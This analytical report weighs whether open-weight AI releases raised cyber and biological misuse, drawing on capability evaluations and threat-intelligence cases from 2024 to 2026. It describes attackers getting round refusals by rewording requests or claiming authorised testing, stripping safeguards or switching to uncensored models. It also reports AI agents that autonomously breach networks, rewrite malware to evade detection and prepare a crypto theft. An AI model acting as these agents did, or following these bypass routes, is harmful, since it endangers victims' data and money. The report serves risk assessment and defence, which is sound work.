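Evaluators test for misuse in three main ways. They run automated tests, in which software scores a model's attempts at a set of tasks. They ask specialists to try to get harmful help from the model. They also run uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).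 A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator set up the test badly.

### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1

Meta described two uplift trials of Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In one, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attacked a simulated target using the open internet, then attacked a different target of similar difficulty with Llama's help as well. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Everyone had Llama on the second attempt, so practice should, if anything, have exaggerated its benefit. But with only 31 people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

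The other trial concerned chemical and biological weapons. Pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama, and specialists graded the plans. Meta again found no significant uplift, but it had a commercial interest in that result because it wanted to release the model. The trial also didn't require anyone to make anything in a laboratory.

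Criminals can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a test of the model as released may understate what it can do for them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' usable chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, and the increase was greater in larger models. FAR.AI, the non-profit research group that did the work, has no model to sell. The study didn't compare the altered models with a search engine or an older model, so it doesn't show whether they offered criminals anything more.

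MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, ran an early test of DeepSeek-R1. Its *OCCULT* (2025) reports that R1 correctly answered more than 90 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions about offensive cyber operations. Because the questions test only knowledge, a high score does not show that R1 could break into a network.

CAISI tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals), the May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of the US government, which wants American AI to stay ahead of China's. The results suggest that R1 was easy to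 misuse but of limited help with a difficult attack.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how harmful a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it to work as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that involve recovering a hidden piece of text.

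Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI chose the threshold and wanted to release the model, so its assessment was not independent. Testing the model after this training was still better suited to open weights than testing it unaltered.

The biology scores are less reassuring than the verdict. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of troubleshooting and tacit laboratory knowledge, which scientists usually pick up by practice. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

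Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology, without advancing the frontier much. That conclusion is reasonable if the baseline is R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which had come out only in May and July. Comparing the release with open-weight models from a year earlier might have shown a larger increase.

At the end of 2025, open-weight models were still worse at hacking than the leading American models. CAISI evaluated one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, that November and found that it was the most capable model from any Chinese developer but still behind the leading American ones.

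### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

By mid-2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had developed a harder test of hacking skill, called ExploitBench. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Software runs the exploit and scores it out of 16, with full marks for making V8 run code of the attacker's choosing.

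GLM-5.2 scored below Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in CAISI's cyber tests. It earned 21 per cent of the available points on ExploitBench, against 38 for Opus 4.8 and 41 for GPT-5.5. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent, Opus 4.8 solved 48 and GPT-5.5 solved 71. These results do not support Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which described GLM-5.2 as rivalling the other two models in agentic work at roughly half the cost.

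The security company Irregular, which has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, tested GLM-5.2 in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). The model solved some self-contained tasks that required several steps of exploitation, but it completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. In those scenarios, it often got through the reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to carry the attack further.

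A criminal could make up for some of that weakness by supervising the model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, so an AI agent that helps privately with many tasks could greatly change it. Saxe describes a person who manages a team of agents and moves them from one stage of an attack to the next. Tests in which the model works alone can't measure how much such a person would gain. Saxe's prediction is plausible, but the test results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

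GLM-5.2's refusals would not have been much of an obstacle. CAISI gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill but state no criminal purpose. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed. Removing them would probably have made little difference to exploit writing, since the model already complied with those tasks.

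Kimi K3, whose weights followed in July, did better. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, but never reached the top level, which requires running arbitrary code. The most capable closed models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

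Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two of the closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access to them.

### GLM-5.3

According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding software flaws. Baptista and Chen reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, scored 78 per cent. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-writing tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws, Z.ai reported a score slightly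 above that of Mythos 5.

Z.ai had an interest in high scores, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, obtained a similar result. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 52 per cent on ExploitBench in the institute's test. It reached the top level on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The institute estimated that running all 41 tasks would cost $679 at the service's prices, or about $17 each.

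| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | CAISI; Japan's institute also found 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% to 38% | Japan's institute; CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% to 61% | Japan's institute; Z.ai; CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | Z.ai |

The evaluators used different settings, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, CAISI's score of 61 per cent for GLM-5.3 is based on the best of three attempts at each task, whereas Japan's institute allowed one.

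The Japanese test also shows that a low score can badly understate what a model can do. GLM-5.3 scored only 4 per cent on its first run, less than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, the score rose more than thirteenfold. If it had stopped after the first run, it would have reported that GLM-5.3 was safer than GLM-5.2. Low scores for earlier open-weight models could contain similar errors, especially where only one evaluator tested them.

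Anthropic made a comparison close to the one that matters most for the time-window argument. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. They also used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but these failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had reasons to stress both findings. The public bodies' ExploitBench scores make the exploit finding more credible. The safeguard finding matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service.

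GLM-5.3 also did better at longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model, and said it had first seen the same pattern in the closed GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.3 therefore lagged GPT-5.2 by about eight months, slightly more than the 4 to 7 months AISI had estimated for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

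Some of GLM-5.3's success may have come from memory. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes by supplying an early clue and sometimes by supporting a conclusion the model had already reached. ExploitBench has a related weakness, because its flaws are public and the model may have seen analyses of them during training. Such knowledge would still help a criminal attack a company that hasn't installed its updates, though it would help less with an unpublished flaw. Axios reports that Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software. This suggests that they can do more than remember, though the count is the company's own.

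### Biology

The evidence on biology is thinner and mostly concerns closed models. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of those with language models (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet (five people). These numbers are too small to show much either way.

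Novices with models had higher success rates than those without on four of the five tasks. A later statistical analysis estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have somewhat reduced novices' success or more than doubled it.

Novices gained far more from language models on tasks done entirely on a computer. Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, and the non-profit SecureBio reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A good answer can evidently help someone pass a written test without giving them the practical skill to do an experiment. Neither study measured the effect of an open-weight model on its own, so Meta's planning exercise with Llama is the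 closest to direct evidence.

Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 at 90.9. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The results show weak safeguards and strong general knowledge of science, but they do not show that GLM-5.2 would help a novice in a laboratory.

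Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but that does not prove the two are similar in what they could contribute to weapons development.

### What the tests leave out

A successful test shows what a model can do under the conditions the evaluator chose. ExploitBench runs V8 without the other barriers that Chrome puts between a web page and the rest of the computer. As 日本時事新聞 notes, an exploit that works in the test would not necessarily get past those barriers. The simulated company network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route to the target. On a monitored network, defenders might stop the attack after the model's first noticeable mistake.

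The tests also leave the attacker out. Zhang complains that developers rarely state whom they have in mind, and proposes that they specify six things before testing:

- technical skill
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisation
- infrastructure
- money
- time

An experienced ransomware gang and an inexperienced teenager could get very different results from the same model. The amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it. If a model makes an attack ten times easier but hardly anyone wants to carry it out, there may be no visible change.

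Money and equipment matter most for people who want to run a model privately. CAISI used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 is more dangerous but has only 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it should need less equipment. Criminals could rent that equipment or use somebody else's. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models in cloud systems they had broken into.

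Other omissions make the models look weaker than they are, because criminals can give a model better tools, retrain it, take over when it gets stuck and try as often as they like. Japan's institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not prove that an open-weight model lacks it.

### Which releases could have produced a visible rise

The table sorts the releases from Llama 3.1 to GLM-5.3 by the harm these tests measured. It shows what a reasonable observer could have expected from each model's abilities before looking at any record of attacks.

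| Type of harm | Rise unlikely to be visible | Visible rise possible |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks that a model carries out largely alone | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3, against small and weakly defended networks; GLM-5.3 |
| Exploits for known software flaws | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, gpt-oss | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to a limited extent; GLM-5.3 |
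| Hacking by people who use a model as an assistant | Llama 3.1 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Biological attacks | All | None |

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss are missing from the third row because the tests don't establish how much these models would have helped a hacker who was doing most of the work. They may have saved such hackers some time, but closed models and ordinary tools could do that too, and a small time saving would be hard to see in crime statistics.

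The best of the models may already help someone with laboratory training, so the biological entry does not mean that they are harmless. Biological attacks are so rare that even a large increase in the risk would probably produce no attack within a few months.

The table omits fraud and phishing because these tests did not measure them. Llama 3.1 could write persuasive messages, but earlier models could too, so criminals had little reason to wait for a better model.

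For hacking, the two years from July 2024 to the summer of 2026 were a weak test of the time-window argument. GLM-5.3 is a much stronger test because it outscored Opus 4.8, a closed model that the public could use only with safeguards in place, and came close to Mythos Preview, which most criminals could not use at all. If the open release of such skills causes harm, attacks through known flaws should increase from September 2026 onwards.

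## Open-weight models in threat-intelligence reports, 2024 to summer 2026

In threat-intelligence reports, companies and government agencies describe malicious activity they have investigated. These reports are the main public record of which AI models criminals and spies have used. Those from the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 to the summer of 2026 contain a few cases involving open-weight models and many more involving closed ones. Part of that difference comes from how investigators find cases.

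### What investigators can see

A company that runs a closed model can see what happens on its own service. Anthropic, for example, gives malicious users a risk score based on their activity in Claude's apps and API, the output of automated classifiers, and other intelligence. An attacker's prompts reveal a lot about what the attacker wanted, but much less about what happened afterwards. When OpenAI banned a romance-scam network in Cambodia, its main evidence of the network's income was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) acknowledges that the company could not verify those figures.

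The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as the most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of total misuse.

Security companies and government agencies usually start from the victim's side, examining customers' networks, malicious files and servers that attackers have left exposed. Such evidence seldom reveals which model an attacker used, because a phishing email looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Investigators can identify the model easily only if the malware contacts it during the attack or if they obtain the attacker's files.

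Outsiders cannot directly see how self-hosted models are used. Investigators mostly find out when somebody makes a mistake, which is also true of many cases involving closed models. In the cases below, an AI agent put its owner's files on the open internet, a hacker left his working directory on somebody else's server, and a propagandist showed his code on television. A careful person running a model on private hardware would probably not appear in any of these reports.

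### Documented uses of open-weight models

The best-documented case of self-hosting is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the network ran its own AI servers with money from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a television interview in which John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future thinks the model was probably one of two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

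Dougan had a reason to want a model he could alter. In Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased against Russian views and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train a model on. No closed-model company would knowingly have helped him with that training.

It is less clear that the model made CopyCop more harmful. The network created at least 300 websites in 2025, but Recorded Future saw only marginal improvements in its methods. Uncensoring a model can make it worse at following instructions, and some articles went online with the model's remarks to its user still in the text. The AI-written articles mostly served to make the sites look like real news outlets. The stories that spread on social media were typically deepfakes, dossiers and staged interviews, which a Moscow organisation working with Dougan had probably prepared. Of 35 new sites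 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had sent to government bodies from hijacked email accounts. According to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA discovers LAMEHUG malware* (2025), the malware contacted Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's online service. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attack software, records that the model wrote one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents. The malware ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

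Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that CERT-UA linked the malware LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not explain how it reached that conclusion.

The model seems to have contributed little to the LAMEHUG attack. Whoever wrote the rest of the malware could have written the commands the model generated in advance, and SecuriTricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) says the attack looks like a proof of concept. Generating code during an attack may make malware harder to recognise, but that doesn't require open weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware found in September 2025 that did something similar with Google's closed model,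 Gemini.

Criminals also sell chatbots that are supposed to answer anything, and these run on both open-weight and closed models. The security company Cato Networks found that tools sold as "WormGPT" in 2025 ran on xAI's closed model Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model first released in December 2023 (reported by Greig in The Record). Another service, Nytheon AI, used several open-weight models, which its makers had compressed to run on ordinary hardware and given the same instruction to ignore the usual rules (Cato Networks, 2025). The sellers of a third service, Xanthorox, claimed to have their own model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones, so advertisements are poor evidence of what a criminal chatbot runs on.

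The only case in which DeepSeek-R1 is named was discovered because a user of open-weight models also used ChatGPT. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. One report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition model. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, but says the operations appeared to focus on open-weight models running locally.

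The same user had asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model had refused. By the end of the month the user was asking it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal did not prevent the campaign, though nobody knows whether an open-weight model or the staff planned it. The campaign had little visible effect. Most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement, and the videos on one YouTube channel had no more than four views each.

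In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer. In a session on 7 May, the hacker gave the model an initial task and it continued alone. It searched for systems with a known flaw and tried published attack code on them. When that failed, it compared ten families of software, picked a new target and tried again. The second attempt also failed, because none of the systems it found had the settings that the published attack needed.

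The open-weight model's attacks all failed, but the hacker succeeded when working manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which runs on a closed model, may have helped with these manual attacks. The hacker had given it full access to folders of attack code, and Unit 42 calls it notable that those folders matched the successful campaigns. Codex's chat logs had not survived on the server, so Unit 42 could not tell what it had done.

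The hacker used the DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service rather than self-hosting it. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because Western companies' safeguards got in the way. OpenAI partly supported this by confirming that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. There is much less evidence about Claude, since the recovered history contained only ten entries, all routine checks or set-up.

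Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from August 2026, describes a case that better fits the claim that open-weight releases increased harm. A Spanish-speaking hacker wanted an AI agent to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The agent's model refused, and the hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work. At least once, the agent copied an app's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal.

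Uncensored models are usually altered open-weight models, so this theft probably depended on released weights. It is the clearest example from the period of an attacker who couldn't get past one model's refusal and got help from another instead. But Talos does not identify the uncensored model, so the case can't be matched to a release date, and an older, weaker model might have worked just as well.

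### Closed models in the same period

The most damaging intrusions that investigators described in these two years involved closed models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about thirty targets, a few of which the group broke into. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the group had built an attack framework around Claude Code, the company's programming agent, so that the model could carry out operations without direct human involvement.

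A year later, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this approach. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In a separate case, criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

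In the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia use Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. It judged that none of them had gained a capability that fundamentally changed the threat. Anthropic's later cases are more serious, perhaps because models improved in 2026 or because Anthropic selected its most striking cases.

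Attackers did not always need skill. In June 2026 the research group OALABS described a young man, apparently in Addis Ababa, who had used Claude Code and Codex to break into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave Claude only a vague request and let it find the weakness, write the attack code and collect the data. He also carelessly had Claude edit a CV with his full name on it. The logs contained no proof that he made any money.

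The owner of a server the attacker had broken into found his files and gave them to OALABS. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had uncovered the case. Across more than 1,000 sessions, Claude had blocked him nine times and Codex once, and he usually got round the block by rewording the request. He typically said he was doing authorised security testing, which many legitimate users also say.

Attackers could also use closed models without opening their own accounts. The OALABS hacker used copies of Claude Code he had stolen from other people. One of the criminals in the ShinyHunters cases used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Talos saw signs of the same practice, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts instead of paying. A criminal who can get a stolen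 account has less reason to set up a private server, because somebody else pays the bill and the developer's records show the wrong user.

Sorting these cases into "open" and "closed" oversimplifies them. OpenAI notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, and each company sees only what happens on its own service. The hacker Unit 42 described had set up DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax, Claude and Codex on one server. If only OpenAI had reported on this hacker, the case would have counted as misuse of a closed model.

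### What criminals discuss and prefer

Talos's collection is the most useful evidence on which models attackers prefer, because it covers many attackers and did not come from an AI developer. Axios says it shows hackers at all skill levels using mostly closed models. However, Talos collected the logs that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's computer. These tools mainly run closed models, so a search for their logs would miss many people who used something else.

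Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), by contrast, describes a shift towards models that criminals run on their own machines. Flashpoint, which sells monitoring of criminal forums, counted over 22 million posts about illicit uses of AI in the first half of 2026, but the count includes a lot of repetitive advertising and doesn't separate open models from closed ones. Flashpoint also says that criminals who run models privately have less need to discuss them on forums. If so, forum posts are a poor measure of how many have switched, and the claim of a shift relies largely on the judgement of Flashpoint's analysts.

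There is firmer evidence that altered models are easy to get. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of open-weight models with modified safeguards. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2 per cent of unsafe requests, while a sample of 20 modified models complied far more often. The security company ThreatDown separately found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored". People also download such models to write fiction, do security research or avoid pointless refusals, so the number available does not show how often they are used for crime.

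The individual cases suggest that attackers wanted a capable model that would do as they asked, and did not much care who held the weights. CopyCop is the main exception, because Dougan wanted to retrain the model. The Chinese police user may be another, since a state agency has reason to keep its files off American servers. However, that user also pasted some of the files into ChatGPT.

### Did reported misuse rise after a release?

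The table lists the first attributed misuse of each model in these investigations. "None" means that no investigation attributed misuse to the model, though someone may still have misused it. The intervals are upper limits, because an attacker may have started months before anybody noticed. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were too small to count as near-frontier, but the table includes them because there is evidence that they were misused.

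| Open-weight model | Weights public | First attributed misuse | Months between, at most | Self-hosted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | April 2024 | CopyCop, October 2024 | 6 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | None | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba) | November 2024 | LAMEHUG, July 2025 | 8 | No, through Hugging Face |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Chinese police teams, reported February 2026 | 13 | Probably, but unconfirmed |
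| Qwen3, Kimi K2, gpt-oss | April to August 2025 | None | – | – |
| DeepSeek, version not stated | Unknown | Unit 42's hacker, May 2026 | Unknown | No, through DeepSeek |
| GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | June and July 2026 | None by August 2026 | – | – |

These cases show that people misused open-weight models, but not that misuse rose after any release. Nobody counted cases in the same way before and after a release, and there is hardly any earlier reporting to compare with. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in early 2024, only months before Llama 3.1 came out. The earlier reports listed in Anthropic's September 2026 edition all date from 2025, after the release of R1.

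The timing of the reported cases does not suggest a rise either. They are scattered, and the two in which the model is most clearly identified involve small models doing simple work. R1 appears only in an unconfirmed claim about an experiment. This fits the capability tests, in which most of these models looked too weak to cause a visible rise in network attacks.

Only some of the cases are relevant to open weights. The hacker in Unit 42's report could have used DeepSeek's service even if the weights had been private. Private weights would have kept Qwen2.5-Coder off Hugging Face, but APT28 could have used Gemini or another closed model for the same purpose. CopyCop is the strongest example because it depended on weights that Dougan could alter and run without outside monitoring. The Telegram case may be just as strong, but there is too little information about the model to be sure.

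### Why closed models dominate the reports

Closed models could account for most reported cases even if attackers used open-weight models just as often. Anthropic and OpenAI search their own services for malicious users and publish what they find, but nobody can do the same for open-weight models running on private servers. If investigators were ten times as likely to discover misuse of a closed model, equal use would produce ten reported closed-model cases for every open-weight one. Nobody knows the real ratio of detection rates, but it is surely well above one.

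Cases discovered through attackers' own mistakes are a fairer sample, because an exposed server could reveal the use of either an open-weight or a closed model. OALABS found a hacker using Claude and Codex on one such server, and Unit 42 found a hacker using mainly DeepSeek on another. Two servers are far too few to estimate the ratio of open-weight to closed model use. This kind of sample also misses people who run a model on a machine at home, because they are less likely to expose it to the internet.

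Sceptics reasonably reply that attackers had little need for open weights, because closed models were more capable and their safeguards often failed. Talos found that most attackers got past a refusal simply by claiming to have permission. If a criminal could subscribe to a stronger model, or steal someone else's subscription, releasing a weaker one would add little harm. On this view, closed models appear most often in the reports because attackers used them most.

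That reply does not hold for every attacker. OpenAI disabled an account it linked to the hacker Unit 42 described, and the Spanish-speaking hacker in Talos's report gave up on the model that refused. Even when safeguards don't stop an attack, they can produce evidence. The Russian group did its work on Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could trace the group's methods and share what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Nobody could have done this if the group had run a model on a private server.

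The reply also weakens as open-weight models improve. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, identifies the models in the OALABS case as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that by the time he was writing, the hacker could have achieved the same automation with Qwen 3.6 running locally. Nobody has tested this by repeating the attacks, and Uren cites an independent evaluation in which another open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, did well on structured security tasks but was worse than those two closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. If Uren is right, ordinary hackers could now move to private hardware without losing much capability, though they would still need a reason to switch.

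Attackers would have a stronger reason to use an open-weight model if it could do something that closed models would not do for them. Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, up to August 2026, apart from one illicit attempt at distillation (training another model on their output). Anthropic could have missed some misuse, and it benefits from saying that its safeguards work. But if the finding is broadly correct, the sceptics' reply explains why earlier open releases made little difference and does not apply to GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

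## The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks rose in several countries about a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026. No earlier open-weight release had preceded such a clear increase. But a free attack framework called ARTEX had come out a few weeks before the weights, and the attackers who used it mostly ran a cheap DeepSeek model, not GLM-5.3.

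### ARTEX and its campaigns

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them with little further direction. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight one, such as DeepSeek or Kimi.

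An account called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July, according to the FBI and the security engineer Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates it to August. The FBI estimates that the project gained 1,500 to 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, it came out around 30 July, so the sources may differ by only a few days.

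| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July or August | Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX |
| August | Earliest malicious use of ARTEX known to the FBI |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 25 September | A hacker's AI agents start attacking more than 1,200 websites |
| Late September to early October | Seven South Korean financial institutions disclose breaches |
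| 8 October | The developer withdraws ARTEX |
| 17 October | An espionage group begins an 11-day campaign with ARTEX |
| 21 October | Microsoft reports the ConnectWise compromise |

Vehent identifies the attackers' main model as DeepSeek v4.1-flash but doesn't say when its weights were released. If they were released in August or September, this cheap model is as plausible a cause of the autumn rise in attacks as ARTEX, but if they were released in the spring, the model alone can't explain why the rise came in the autumn.

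The Korean breaches made ARTEX widely known. The attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. The US security company CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files and session histories on the operators' servers and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The suspect may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

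The attackers got in through a service for checking a loan's progress and a mobile system for employees. Vehent explains that neither system properly checked whether the person requesting a record was entitled to see it, a flaw that security testers have been reporting for twenty years. An agent could therefore request one record after another, and no single request looked unusual.

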